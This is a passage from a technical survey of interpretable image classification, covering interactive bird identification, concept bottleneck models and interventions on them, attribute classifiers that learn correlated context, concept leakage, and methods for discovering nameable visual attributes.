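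The attributes were useful as additional inputs but worked poorly as a bottleneck, where the classifier had to rely on them alone. Branson and colleagues suggest that a list of attributes may be too short to separate similar species. Joint training also makes the attribute names less reliable as descriptions of the scores. Kumar and colleagues avoided this risk by training their face attribute classifiers first and then leaving them unchanged. In joint training, a fixed table of which species have which attributes still influences the scores, but the objective has no term for whether an individual score matches its named attribute.

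### Tests with real users

The simulations assumed that a user stops as soon as the right species appears and never stops at a wrong one. To see what people actually do, Branson and colleagues asked 27 people to each identify ten birds using a web version of the system. Users could open a gallery of photographs for any suggested species before choosing it.

The 20 people with no experience of birding or the interface were right 54 percent of the time and averaged 73.7 seconds per bird. Many of their errors came at the last step, when they accepted a similar species because several sparrows look nearly the same to a beginner. Three expert birders used the same interface and reached 93 percent accuracy in 31.9 seconds.

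Beginners who first practiced on three training pictures took 52.7 seconds per bird, compared with 99.6 seconds for those who practiced on only one, with similar error rates. This suggests that much of the gap between 20.53 seconds in simulation and 73.7 in the study came from reading instructions and checking galleries, which the simulation didn't count. The vision program was also weaker at the time of the study, when it was about 30 percent accurate on its own.

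Five people also used whatbird.com, where they took an average of 219 seconds per bird and chose species more distantly related to the correct one. The sample is very small, but the difference in time is large. Branson and colleagues attribute this difference to computer vision and to a model that tolerates wrong answers.

By the time they published, their improved vision program was right about 55 percent of the time without anyone answering questions, roughly as often as beginners had been with the weaker program's help. The figures come from different sets of pictures, but they suggest that better vision could quickly make a beginner's answers less valuable.

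### Users without the vocabulary

To answer attribute questions, users must understand terms such as "crown" and "wing bar". *Similarity Comparisons for Interactive Fine-Grained Categorization* (Wah, Van Horn and colleagues, 2014) replaced these terms with pictures. Users see several sets of images and judge which set is most similar to the bird they want to identify.

To interpret these judgments, the program places the 200 species in a learned space where similar-looking species are close together. When the user picks a set of pictures, the program raises the probability of species near that set. Wah and colleagues place whole species in the space rather than individual photographs, which requires far fewer comparisons.

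Like simile classifiers for faces, the pictures capture resemblances that people couldn't describe, but they don't show which feature a resemblance depends on. In their experiments, Wah and colleagues also used the attribute labels from CUB-200-2011 to simulate how people perceive similarity. These simulated users notice the differences that the attribute list covers, whereas a real beginner may pay more attention to the background or the bird's pose.

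Branson and colleagues turned their system into a website and an iPad app. Later tools relied more on training data. *Lean Multiclass Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes how Merlin, a bird identification app, and iNaturalist, a site for recording wildlife, could train classifiers on users' observations and then help beginners label new ones. Here, people mostly supply species names for training rather than attribute values for a single photograph.

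### An answer and an intervention

Answering "yes" to "Is the shoulder red?" affects the decision differently from changing a concept bottleneck model's "red shoulder" score to 1, although the two actions look the same to the user.

After each answer, the program multiplies its current estimate for each species by the probability of that answer for that species, so the new estimate combines the vision program's output with all the answers so far. How much an answer changes the estimate depends on how reliably people answer the question. If people say "yes" equally often for every species, the answer doesn't help distinguish them.

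In the models of Koh and colleagues, an intervention replaces the old value, and the function *f* treats the new one as correct. If the user in the shadow example enters 0 for "red shoulder", a standard concept bottleneck model can't account for the chance that the user missed a shaded patch, because it has no estimate of how often people do. A cautious user could enter 0.3 instead, but would have no data on human error to base that number on.

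Overwriting avoids the double counting in the shadow example. Once someone replaces a strict bottleneck's estimate of shoulder color, the original estimate no longer affects the result, except through any traces in the other concept scores. In the question-answering system, the dark shoulder's effect on the vision program's output remains in the species estimate whatever the user answers.

The two designs also need different data. Estimating how people answer every question for every species takes many human responses. Branson and colleagues describe an alternative that needs fewer. It learns how people answer questions about an attribute in general, such as a blue crown, and applies this to any species that a field guide lists as having it. This lets them add a species without new human answers, much as Lampert and colleagues added unseen animals. A concept bottleneck model needs concept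 labels for training but no record of how users make mistakes.

### Choosing which concept to ask about

Koh and colleagues intervened on concepts in a fixed order, the same for every image. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, brought back the idea of choosing a question for each image. Their method, CooP (Cooperative Prediction), gives every concept *i* that the user hasn't yet supplied a score:

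$$\text{score}_i=\alpha\,H(c_i\mid x)+\beta\,\text{CIS}_i-\gamma\,q_i$$

The first term is the network's uncertainty about the concept. CIS, the concept importance score, measures how much the probability of the currently predicted label is expected to change once the concept's true value is known. The last term is the cost of asking. The researchers tune the three weights on a validation set. The program asks about the concept with the highest score, replaces its predicted value with the true one, and repeats.

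The importance score defined by Chauhan and colleagues can be zero even when a concept is informative. It averages the label's probability over the concept's possible values, then takes the difference from the current probability. Suppose a species has a probability of 0.5, which would become 0.9 if the shoulder is red and 0.1 if it isn't, with both equally likely. The average is still 0.5, so the importance score is zero, although the information gain would be about 0.53 bits. CooP's uncertainty term can compensate for this because it is highest when both values are equally likely. In an ablation test on the birds, each term alone did better than a fixed order, and the two together did best.

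Chauhan and colleagues tested CooP on the birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays, and it did better than a fixed order of questions on all three. The size of the improvement is less clear, because the abstract reports gains of 5 to 10 percent over competitive baselines after five questions, while the results section reports 20 to 25 percent over any fixed order. On the knee X-rays, a method based on reinforcement learning did slightly better than CooP after the first few questions. An idealized policy that used the true label to pick each question did noticeably better than CooP, so the choice of questions could still be improved.

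For the chest X-rays, they also consulted medical experts and assigned each concept a cost of 1 if it was easy to label, 3 if it was moderately difficult and 10 if it was very difficult. Taking these costs into account gave better results for the same total cost, much as taking time into account had helped when choosing questions about birds.

Chauhan and colleagues report better results than the 2010 bird system, and their model does not assume that the image adds no information about an attribute once the species is known. It also uses a deep network trained on ImageNet, so the improvement may not come only from choosing better questions. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) cites related work by other groups, including a study of the intervention procedure and another on learning from uncertain concepts through interventions.

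CooP's experiments took their answers from dataset labels rather than from people. This matters for the birds because a photograph's label can describe something the photograph doesn't show. Following Koh and colleagues, the researchers gave every photograph of a species the same attribute values by majority vote, then dropped rare attributes, which left 112. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having them.

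CooP tends to select questions about exactly these attributes, because the network's predictions are most uncertain for attributes that aren't visible in the image. In one example, the fixed order included questions about bill shape and wing color, which the network could largely infer from the image. CooP selected questions about the color under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. The simulated user answered correctly from the species' label. A real user with only the photograph would have to guess, and the model would treat the guess as the true value.

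## Attribute classifiers that learn correlated context

If every crow photograph has the label "black wing", a network can predict the label by recognizing the crow from its beak. The score is then accurate but doesn't measure wing color. Attribute classifiers had the same problem a decade before concept bottleneck models. A classifier trained on the label "brown" may detect correlated context, meaning something that tends to appear with brown in the training images, instead of the color itself.

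### Brown animals in the forest

Suppose every brown animal in a training set lives in a forest and no other animal does. The table compares two rules a "brown" classifier could learn from these photographs, detecting brown fur and detecting trees.

| Photograph | Role | Correct label | Fur rule | Tree rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown bear among trees | Training | brown | brown | brown |
| Moose among trees | Training | brown | brown | brown |
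| Polar bear on ice | Training | not brown | not brown | not brown |
| Beaver among trees | Held-out test | brown | brown | brown |
| Arctic hare on snow | Held-out test | not brown | not brown | not brown |
| Camel in a desert | New animal | brown | brown | not brown |
| Panda among trees | New animal | not brown | not brown | brown |

Both rules give the right answer on every training and test photograph. Pictures like the camel and the panda would show the difference between the rules, but the original collection has none, so testing on a held-out part of it can't distinguish them.

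The difficulty remains when the correlation is imperfect, as most real correlations are. If two rules disagree on a fraction δ of the images in a collection, their accuracies on that collection differ by at most δ. If δ is 2 percent, a classifier that detects trees instead of fur loses at most two percentage points of accuracy, and a test set of 200 photographs contains only about four on which the rules disagree. The same limit applies to concept accuracy, which measures how well Koh and colleagues' concept scores match the concept labels.

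*Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share* (Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman, 2014) explains why attributes are more exposed to this problem than object categories. Each pixel usually belongs to one object, but the same patch can be brown, round and shiny at once. It is easy to draw a box around a car, but nobody can say exactly where "pointiness" begins and ends. A training set also contains very few of the up to 2*ᵏ* combinations that *k* yes-or-no attributes allow. In the animal photographs of Lampert and colleagues, all the pictures of a species share the same values for the 85 attributes, so 40 training species supply at most 40 combinations.

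### Selecting features within a category

Farhadi and colleagues used wheels to describe the problem in 2009. In photographs of cars, buses, trains and motorbikes, metal surrounds nearly every wheel. A "wheel" classifier trained on these photographs may learn to detect metal, and will then miss the wooden wheels of a carriage.

To fix this, they chose the features for each attribute within one category at a time. For "wheel", the program first compares cars that have visible wheels with cars that don't. Both kinds are metallic, so features that respond to metal don't help separate them. The program fits a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and keeps the features with nonzero weights. It repeats this for buses, trains and motorbikes, then pools the selected features and uses only those to train a single "wheel" classifier on all the categories.

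To test the method, the group labeled 64 attributes in photographs of 20 common categories, then collected photographs of 12 new categories in which the attributes occur together differently. The correlation between "wheel" and "metallic" was 0.71 in the training collection and 0.17 in the new one. On the new photographs, the predictions for the two attributes had a correlation of 0.56 when the classifiers were trained on all the features and 0.28 when they were trained on selected features. Selection therefore removed almost three quarters of the excess over 0.17.

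Selection also helped with tasks that depend on what the attributes mean. Accuracy at recognizing new categories from written descriptions rose from 25.2 to 32.5 percent. The program's reports of attributes that were unusual for an object, such as skin on a motorbike, were correct 47.3 percent of the time, up from 24.5 percent. Farhadi and colleagues expected no benefit when the training and test categories were the same, because the correlations would be the same too.

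The method needs individually labeled photographs, with examples of each category both with and without the attribute. It therefore can't work on the animal dataset, where every zebra has the same labels. It also fails when two properties vary together within a category. For instance, cars photographed from the side tend to show both wheels and doors, so comparing cars with and without visible wheels could select features that detect doors.

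### Sharing features within groups of attributes

Jayaraman and colleagues trained all the attribute classifiers jointly and used the attributes' meanings to guide which features each classifier used. They grouped related attributes, such as the colors of a bird's belly, so that attributes in the same group would share features and unrelated attributes would use different ones.

Let *w_m* be the weights of the classifier for attribute *m*, and *y_nm* be 1 if image *n* has the attribute and −1 if it doesn't. Training chooses the weights to

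$$\text{minimize}\quad \sum_{m}\sum_{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_{nm}\,x_n\cdot w_m}\big)+\lambda\sum_{d}\sum_{l}\lVert w_d^{S_l}\rVert_2$$

The first term is the classification error. In the second, *S_l* is a group of attributes, and *w_d* with the superscript *S_l* contains that group's weights on feature *d*. The penalty has the same form as Object Bank's. If "brown" and "gray" are in the same group and each has a weight of 1 on a feature, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41. With the same weights, the penalty is 2 for "brown" and "furry", which are in different groups.

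Jayaraman and colleagues say that the groups compete, but their formula does not penalize groups for using the same features. The penalty on "furry" for using a feature is the same whether or not "brown" already uses it. In their experiments each attribute belonged to only one group, so the problem splits into a separate problem for each group, and the texture labels have no effect on the color classifiers.

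The separation must therefore come from sharing within the groups. Suppose "brown" is grouped with "gray", "white" and "red". Measurements of color help with all four attributes, while measurements of tree bark help only with "brown", so training favors color. If every attribute formed its own group, identical labels for "brown" and "forest" would produce identical training problems, and nothing would make the two classifiers differ.

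This makes the choice of groups crucial, and people have to supply them. The bird dataset came with 28 groups, and Lampert had suggested nine for the animals. For the objects of Farhadi and colleagues, the researchers chose 25 of the 64 attributes and sorted them into three groups, following similar suggestions. Grouping attributes takes little work compared with labeling thousands of photographs. Some outside knowledge is unavoidable anyway, since the labels in the forest example don't determine what "brown" means. But the groups don't help when the confused attributes are in the same group. If gray and white often occur on the same animals, sharing features may make the two harder to separate.

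### Tests on atypical photographs and new categories

The researchers trained on some categories and tested on three sets of photographs. The first contained only unseen categories, and the second contained ordinary photographs of the training categories. The third contained only atypical photographs of the training categories, in which an attribute's label differs from the usual one for that category, such as an albino elephant that is not "gray". These atypical photographs serve the same purpose as the camel and the panda.

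The table gives average precision, which measures how well a classifier's scores rank images with the attribute above those without it. A perfect ranking scores 100. Average precision also depends on how common the attribute is in the test set, so scores are comparable between the two methods within a row but not across rows.

| Dataset | Test photographs | Separate classifiers | Grouped training |
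|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Unseen categories | 18.36 | 21.14 |
| Birds | Atypical | 27.06 | 29.62 |
| Birds | Ordinary | 23.69 | 26.54 |
| Animals | Unseen categories | 53.66 | 54.97 |
| Animals | Ordinary | 66.87 | 64.80 |
| Objects | Unseen categories | 27.27 | 29.89 |
| Objects | Atypical | 28.45 | 33.18 |
| Objects | Ordinary | 37.72 | 30.21 |

For animals and objects, grouped training did better where the correlations changed and worse where they stayed the same, as one would expect from classifiers that rely less on context. The drop of 7.5 points on ordinary object photographs suggests how useful the context had been. For birds, grouped training improved all three scores by similar amounts, so part of the gain may come from pooling the labels of related attributes rather than from removing context.

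Atypical photographs also help in choosing λ, the strength of the penalty. In the supplement to *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, scores on atypical bird photographs predicted performance on unseen species well, while scores on ordinary ones predicted it poorly. A developer can therefore build a useful test without new categories if the photographs have individual labels. Good results on this test rule out heavy reliance on the correlations that the atypical photographs break, but the classifier may still rely on a cue that accompanies the attribute in those photographs too.

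For birds, Jayaraman and colleagues also checked which body parts contributed to each score. A linear classifier's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. Because they had computed the features at hand-marked part positions, they could measure each part's contribution directly by adding up the sizes of its products. For one "brown wing" photograph, the separately trained classifier relied on the head, while the grouped one relied almost entirely on the wing. But the published examples cover just five attributes and don't include a count of how often each method relied on the right part.

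A classifier may also rely on context because the property's appearance varies too much. Chen, Jayaraman and colleagues point out in *Divide, Share, and Conquer* that fluffiness looks different on a dog and on a towel. A single classifier for both can use only the features they share, which may be few, so the researchers also developed models that vary by category.

### Context, location and leakage

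In the "brown wing" example, the score responds to a brown head, so it detects the right color in the wrong place. It will be wrong for a bird with a brown head and white wings, whatever the background. In the forest example, the score responds to trees and doesn't detect brown at all. Covering the wing can expose either fault, because neither score depends on the wing.

Leakage can occur even when a score depends on the wing and is always right about its color. Suppose that a dataset contains crows and grackles, all with black wings, and that the "black wing" score is 0.97 for every crow and 0.91 for every grackle because the grackles' feathers are glossier. Each score correctly indicates a black wing, so concept accuracy is perfect. The final classifier can still separate the species without error by placing a boundary at 0.94, even though "black wing" is equally true of both.

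Suppose a user checks a grackle, sees that its wing is black, and replaces 0.91 with 1. This accurate correction moves the score across the boundary and changes the answer from grackle, which was right, to crow.

Information theory offers a way to measure this, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) takes that approach. A natural quantity is the amount by which the scores reduce uncertainty about the label once the true concept values are known:

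$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid c,\hat c)$$

Here *y* is the label, *c* the true concept values, *ĉ* the scores, and *H* the entropy in bits. Knowing that the wing is black leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species, and the exact score removes it, so the leakage is 1 bit. If both species scored 0.94, the leakage would be zero. In a real system the entropies are hard to estimate, especially with a hundred concepts, and many tests therefore compare accuracies instead.

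### One concept that predicted almost everything

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) compares how accurately labels can be predicted from a network's concept scores and from the true concept values. It uses a knee X-ray task in which a model predicts the severity of arthritis from ten medical concepts. Each model in the comparison was given only one concept, which shouldn't be enough to predict severity well.

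They trained the models in three ways. Joint training fits the concept predictor *g* and the label predictor *f* together, using errors on both the concepts and the label. Sequential training fits *g* to the concept labels first, then fits *f* to *g*'s scores. Independent training fits *f* to the true concept values instead. For the tenth concept, the root mean square error in predicted severity was 0.80 for a model that received the concept's true value. It was 0.79 with independent training, 0.75 with sequential training and only 0.44 with joint training.

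The jointly trained model had an error of 0.42 with all ten concepts, so a single score named after one concept carried almost as much useful information as the full set. Joint training therefore does not limit a score to the information in its name. Using only one concept is an extreme case, though, and with all ten, sequential training also reached 0.42, so joint training no longer had an advantage.

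Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps for the bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and three mapping methods failed to highlight the leg for "leg color". The maps were similar for independently trained models, so joint training isn't the only cause. But the researchers suspected that the mapping methods might be unsuitable for the task, so the maps justify further tests but don't prove that the scores ignore the legs.

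### Leakage without access to the labels

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training does not prevent leakage, even though the concept predictor never receives the final labels. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". A classifier that used these correct values could only guess and would be right half the time, but one that used the network's concept scores was right 69 percent of the time.

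The scores still varied because some digits look more like a 4 than others. A concept score depends on an image's distance from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance also reflects the general shape of the digit. The final classifier can use this shape information to separate odd digits from even ones.

The concepts don't even need to mean anything. In another experiment, on images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values and treated each side as a concept. They compared the network's scores with the correct yes-or-no values.

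| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.76% | 59.16% |
| 10 | 73.29% | 82.69% |
| 100 | 78.27% | 92.39% |

A list of 100 meaningless concepts did well, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts in a list are meaningful. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduces this problem, but a long list of yes-or-no values can still describe an image in some detail.

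An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage worse when training is joint. Mahinpei and colleagues used an artificial task in which the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and gave the model concepts for only two of the numbers. When those two have the same sign, they determine the label. Otherwise, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so the concepts allow at most 75 percent accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90 percent, and each of its two concept scores contained information about the third number.

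### Covering the named part

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested whether each concept score depends on the region where the concept appears. They placed a black patch over either the part of the image the concept names or another concept's part, and measured how much the score changed on a scale from 0 to 1. A "tail color" score should change when the patch covers the tail and stay the same when it covers the beak.

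| Dataset | Named part covered | Another part covered |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |

For birds the two changes are nearly equal. This is strong evidence against the assumption that a "tail color" score mainly measures the tail. Training on these labels does little to make the network use the tail, since anything that identifies the species is enough to predict all 112 concepts. The test can't distinguish reliance on context from reliance on the wrong part of the bird, since the network could be using the water behind the bird or its head, and it doesn't measure leakage. Even a large change wouldn't prove that the score measures color, because a patch hides shape as well.

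Raman and colleagues also showed mathematically how correlated concepts make the named part unnecessary. Suppose that *s* other concepts each predict tail color with an error of at most α when present, and that each is present in at least a fraction β of images. Then some predictor can use those concepts alone and have an error of at most

$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

The second term is the chance that no cue is present, if the cues occur independently. With α = 0.02, β = 0.5 and five cues, the limit is about 0.051, so a predictor could be about 95 percent accurate without using the tail.

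But correlation isn't the only cause. Raman and colleagues also made images of triangles and squares in which the shape at one position gave no information about the shape at another. The networks identified every shape correctly, but carefully chosen changes to pixels outside a shape's region still moved its score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. The group calls this "locality leakage", meaning that a score depends on pixels it should ignore, not that it carries extra information about the label. The altered images are unlike anything a camera would produce, so the result shows that outside pixels can affect a score but not that they usually do.

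In a more realistic test, Raman and colleagues compared real images with the same value for a concept and recorded the largest difference between their scores. The difference shrank when the training data included more combinations of concepts. In the forest example, this corresponds to adding camels and pandas.

Newer designs reduced the effect of the patches on the bird scores but did not make the scores depend on the named part. In a design that represents concepts as probability distributions, the score changed by 0.008 when the patch covered the named part and by 0.007 when it covered another part.

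### Removing the extra information

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the final classifier receives it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the label. Unrounded scores gave high accuracy, which could only come from leakage, and rounding reduced it to about 50 percent. Rounding also discards real uncertainty, such as whether a blurred wing is black. The paper's method keeps some of this uncertainty by running the network several times with randomly chosen units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) and rounding the result of each run. This improved accuracy when concepts were ambiguous and kept it near 50 percent when they were uninformative.

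Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, change the training instead. They argue that a component can predict a concept and still contain other information. Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models add a penalty that pushes each component to keep only information relevant to its own concept. In the example of the two black-winged birds, this penalty should bring the values 0.97 and 0.91 closer together, because the difference is unrelated to whether the wing is black.

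Preventing leakage doesn't stop a classifier from learning correlated context. If trees and brown fur always occur together in training, a classifier for "brown" that actually detects trees can give exactly 1 for every brown animal in the training set and 0 for every other. Its scores contain no more information than the labels, so a test for leakage doesn't detect the problem, even though the classifier still gives 0 to a brown camel in an image without trees.

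### Where a correlated detector is good enough

Context can help predict a label. Farhadi and colleagues conceded that learning a correlated attribute is "not necessarily undesirable". Jayaraman and colleagues found that their method tended to fail on blurred photographs and very small objects, where the surroundings help. For similar reasons, the designers of classemes accepted detectors that learn context. Mahinpei and colleagues also saw a use for leakage, because the list of concepts may need revision if the scores predict the label much better than yes-or-no values do. Some researchers now defend leakage outright, as in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026).

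This defense holds as long as nobody relies on the names and new images have the same correlations as the training images. Explanations do rely on the names, so a program that lists "brown" as its reason for choosing "bear" misleads the user if the score came from trees. The apparent importance of each concept can be wrong too. On the birds, Margeloiu and colleagues measured how much each concept contributed to the decision. The contributions in a jointly trained model had an *R*² of only 0.24 with those in a model that used the true concept values, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

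As in the duck example, interventions fail because *f* learned its weights from the faulty scores. If a user corrects the camel's "brown" score from 0 to 1, the decision shifts toward forest animals.

A system that recognizes new categories from descriptions needs attribute scores that reflect the named attributes themselves, because the correlations between attributes change with the categories. Jayaraman and colleagues tested this using Lampert and colleagues' method. Grouped training raised accuracy on ten unseen animals from 26.29 to 30.64 percent, and on 100 unseen bird species from 9.67 to 10.70 percent. On 12 unseen object categories, accuracy fell slightly, from 20.09 to 19.43 percent, even though the attribute scores had improved. The researchers suspected that 25 attributes were too few to make this kind of recognition reliable.

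## Which visual properties can be named, and who chooses them

Adding words to a list of 25 attributes helps only if the new words are good. The first requirement is nameability, the degree to which people can recognize a visual distinction and agree on a word for it. Nameability depends on who is looking and what language they speak. A birder can name a wing bar that a beginner can't. Maji notes in *A Taxonomy of Part and Attribute Discovery Techniques* that some languages have very few color words, in one case only two ("bright" and "dull").

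A vocabulary for recognition needs properties that people can name, that distinguish the categories, and that a program can detect. Each distinction below meets only two of these three requirements.

| Distinction | People can name it | It separates the categories | The program can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Has a beak", for telling bird species apart | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Red shoulder patch", for a program that measures only edges | Yes | Yes | No |
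| Elephants, lions, polar bears and sheep on one side; gorillas, giraffes and giant pandas on the other | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row is a real case from *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes* (Parikh and Grauman, 2011). Parikh and Grauman found a boundary in GIST features that put these animals on opposite sides, but people who looked at the sorted pictures couldn't find a property to name. Simile classifiers were one way to handle cues that people couldn't name, and another was to look for a different boundary that they could name.

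### Experts' lists and shopping text

Most attribute systems started from an expert's list. Cognitive scientists had compiled the 85 animal attributes that Lampert and colleagues used, and the first bird questions came from a field guide. People understand such words, but nobody chose them to suit the categories or image features in use. Parikh and Grauman used eight animals from Lampert's collection, and 31 of the 85 attributes had the same value for all eight, so those attributes couldn't help tell them apart.

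Experts also have to decide how specialized the words should be. In Maji's example, most people can judge the shape of an airplane's nose, but only a specialist understands the type of aluminum alloy used to build it. Untrained workers can label images with everyday words, but these words may be too coarse to distinguish closely related categories.

In 2010, Berg, Berg and Shih, in *Automatic Attribute Discovery and Characterization from Noisy Web Data*, took attribute names from sellers' descriptions instead. They collected 37,795 pictures of shoes, handbags, earrings and ties from a shopping site, along with the descriptions. Any string of up to four words that occurred more than 200 times in the descriptions was a candidate attribute. For each string, they trained a classifier to separate pictures whose descriptions contained it from pictures whose descriptions didn't. They then ranked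 the strings by the classifiers' average precision on held-out pictures, which they called "visualness".

For shoes, "front platform" scored 95 percent and "stiletto" 91 percent, while "pretty" scored 41 and "appeal" 40. The method needs no hand labeling, but it relies on sellers' descriptions, and a seller may well not write "black" under a picture of a black shoe. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that the score therefore depends on both how consistent a property looks and how often people mention it.

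A word can also score high because it correlates with a visual property. "Wedding" scored as a good visual attribute of shoes, and the program classed it as a color, because many wedding shoes share a color scheme.

The program also grouped words that carried the same visual information, to keep near-duplicates out of the vocabulary. This can link "peep-toe" with "open-toe", which rarely occur in the same description because each seller picks one. But the group containing "stiletto" also included "sexy", "fabulous" and "traction". The pictures alone couldn't show which of these words described the heel.

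To check the ranking, Berg and colleagues took the ten most and ten least visual words for each product. Ten workers looked at example pictures whose descriptions did or did not include each word, then labeled new pictures. The researchers ranked the words by how well the workers' labels predicted the descriptions, and called the top half visual. Their division matched the program's for 70 percent of the words for shoes, 80 percent for earrings and handbags, and 90 percent for ties. Chance agreement would be about 50 percent. The result suggests that people can learn the same kinds of patterns as the program, but the workers learned from the same descriptions, so they could also have learned "wedding" as a color.

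*Automatic Attribute Discovery with Neural Activations* (Vittayakorn, Umeda and colleagues, 2016) later mined online text, using the activations of a deep network to measure how visual a word is. Even with better features, text mining misses properties that people don't write down. Parikh and Grauman point out that highways and kitchens are both man-made, and televisions and microwave ovens are both rectangular, but people rarely mention such obvious facts next to a picture.

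### Asking people to name a direction

Parikh and Grauman reversed the order. Their program first finds a boundary that separates categories, then asks a person for its name. It starts with photographs labeled only by category and repeats these steps:

1. It classifies the training images using the attributes named so far, and picks out a group of categories that it often confuses with one another.
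2. It splits the images of those categories into two sets with the widest possible margin between them. It then moves each image to the set that holds most of its category and trains a linear SVM on the result. The SVM's boundary is the candidate attribute.
3. It estimates whether people could name the candidate. If that seems unlikely, it drops the candidate and looks for another.
4. Otherwise, it shows a person 45 images in 15 columns, ordered from one side of the boundary to the other. For each column, it chooses the three images closest to the median in all other directions, so that as little as possible changes from left to right except the candidate property.
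5. The person names the property or rejects it. If the person gives a name, the program adds the attribute to the vocabulary and retrains the category classifier.

The category classifier receives only a yes or no for each named attribute, which makes this a strict bottleneck with rounded scores.

For the third step, Parikh and Grauman guessed that nameable boundaries resemble one another. A linear boundary is just a list of weights and a constant, which can be treated as a point θ in space. The program fits a few flattened clouds to the points for boundaries that people have already named, and computes how probable the new point is under them:

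$$p(\theta)=\sum_{k}\pi_k\,\mathcal N\!\left(\theta;\ \mu_k,\ W_kW_k^{\top}+\sigma_k^2 I\right)$$

Each cloud *k* has a center μ*ₖ*, a share π*ₖ* of the points, a few main directions of spread in *Wₖ* and a small spread σ*ₖ* in every direction. The program doesn't show a candidate if the probability is below a threshold. It could keep proposing properties like the ones it already has, but Parikh and Grauman expected the first step to counteract this, because that step always looks for whatever the current vocabulary fails to separate.

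### What people named

The experiment used two image collections, one of eight kinds of outdoor scene and one of eight animals, with 200 training and 100 test images per category. The program used GIST and color features separately on each collection, which made four cases. In each case, Parikh and Grauman generated 247 boundaries, one for every subset of two or more categories. They showed each boundary to 20 Mechanical Turk workers, recorded the answers, and used them to simulate many runs of the loop.

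Workers named the property that changed from left to right and rated it from 1 ("very subtle") to 4 ("obvious"). They could not use the names of objects, scenes or animals. A boundary counted as nameable if its average rating was above 3. The scale had no option for "unnameable", so that workers would keep looking for a pattern. This may have inflated the ratings, 76 percent of which were 3 or 4.

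Even for the 50 most obvious boundaries, only about 12 of the 20 workers gave the same word, compared with about 6 for the 50 subtlest. Parikh and Grauman didn't require agreement, since their system adapts to the person using it. That is reasonable if the person who names an attribute also reads the output, but a stranger has much less information about what the name means.

Some names also describe things that a picture can't show. Workers called animal boundaries "endangered", "lonely" and "unfriendly", and one scene boundary "educational establishments". They had apparently recognized the animals or places and added what they knew about them. Correlated context can mislead workers too. They may write "spotted" for a boundary that depends on the dry grass behind the spotted animals.

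The program predicted nameability better than chance in all four cases. Using these predictions, it collected more named attributes for the same number of questions and classified new images more accurately than a version that always proposed the most discriminative boundary. This supports the guess that nameable boundaries have something in common, at least within one set of features. Using every boundary the program found, named or not, gave higher accuracy still. Parikh and Grauman describe this difference as the accuracy lost by requiring names.

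They also compared their attributes with experts' lists of the same length. The discovered attributes gave higher accuracy on animals with both kinds of features and on scenes with color features. Part of the advantage on animals may come from the order in which attributes were added, since the program chose each new discovered attribute to resolve current confusions but drew the experts' attributes at random. But on scenes with GIST features, the experts' list gave higher accuracy. Its six properties came from Oliva and Torralba's work, and GIST was designed to measure exactly those properties. An expert's vocabulary can therefore work very well when the features are designed to fit it.

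### Names for parts of birds and butterflies

Boundaries in features of the whole image are of little help with a "white belly". In 2012, Duan, Parikh and colleagues, in *Discovering Localized Attributes for Fine-grained Recognition*, extended the loop to parts of an object. Their program picks the two species that are hardest to separate with the current attributes, cuts each photograph into 100 to 150 overlapping regions, and selects one region per image by minimizing

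$$E=-\sum_i y_i\,w\cdot f(l_i)+\sum_{i,j}\psi(l_i,l_j)$$

Here *lᵢ* is the region chosen in image *i*, *f*(*lᵢ*) describes its appearance, and *yᵢ* is 1 for one species and −1 for the other. The first term favors regions that a linear classifier can separate. The function ψ favors regions that look alike and lie in similar places within the first species, and that differ from those in the second. The program alternates between choosing regions and retraining the weights. It finds five candidates at a time and penalizes overlap so that they don't all cover the same feature, such as a red head.

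The program predicts which candidates people will find meaningful by checking whether the highlighted regions fall on the same part of the animal in every image. Ten workers then look at these regions and give a part and a descriptive word, such as "belly" and "white". The researchers keep a candidate if the workers' average confidence is above 3 on a four-point scale.

In tests on 25 bird species, classification was more accurate with these attributes than with the experts' attributes supplied with the dataset. Unlike Parikh and Grauman, Duan and colleagues also checked the names. Some of the workers' names matched attributes in the bird dataset, so the group could compare the detectors with labels not used in the discovery. They used equal numbers of images with and without each attribute, so guessing would be right half the time.

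| Name given by workers | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|
| Red eye | 83.3% |
| Red forehead | 75.7% |
| Yellow belly | 72.5% |
| Spotted wing | 67.2% |
| White crown | 61.7% |
| Orange leg | 60.3% |

Workers had been confident about all these names, but the "orange leg" detector was only ten points better than guessing. The workers had judged regions that the program selected in training images, so their confidence in a name doesn't show whether the detector can find the same property in a new photograph.

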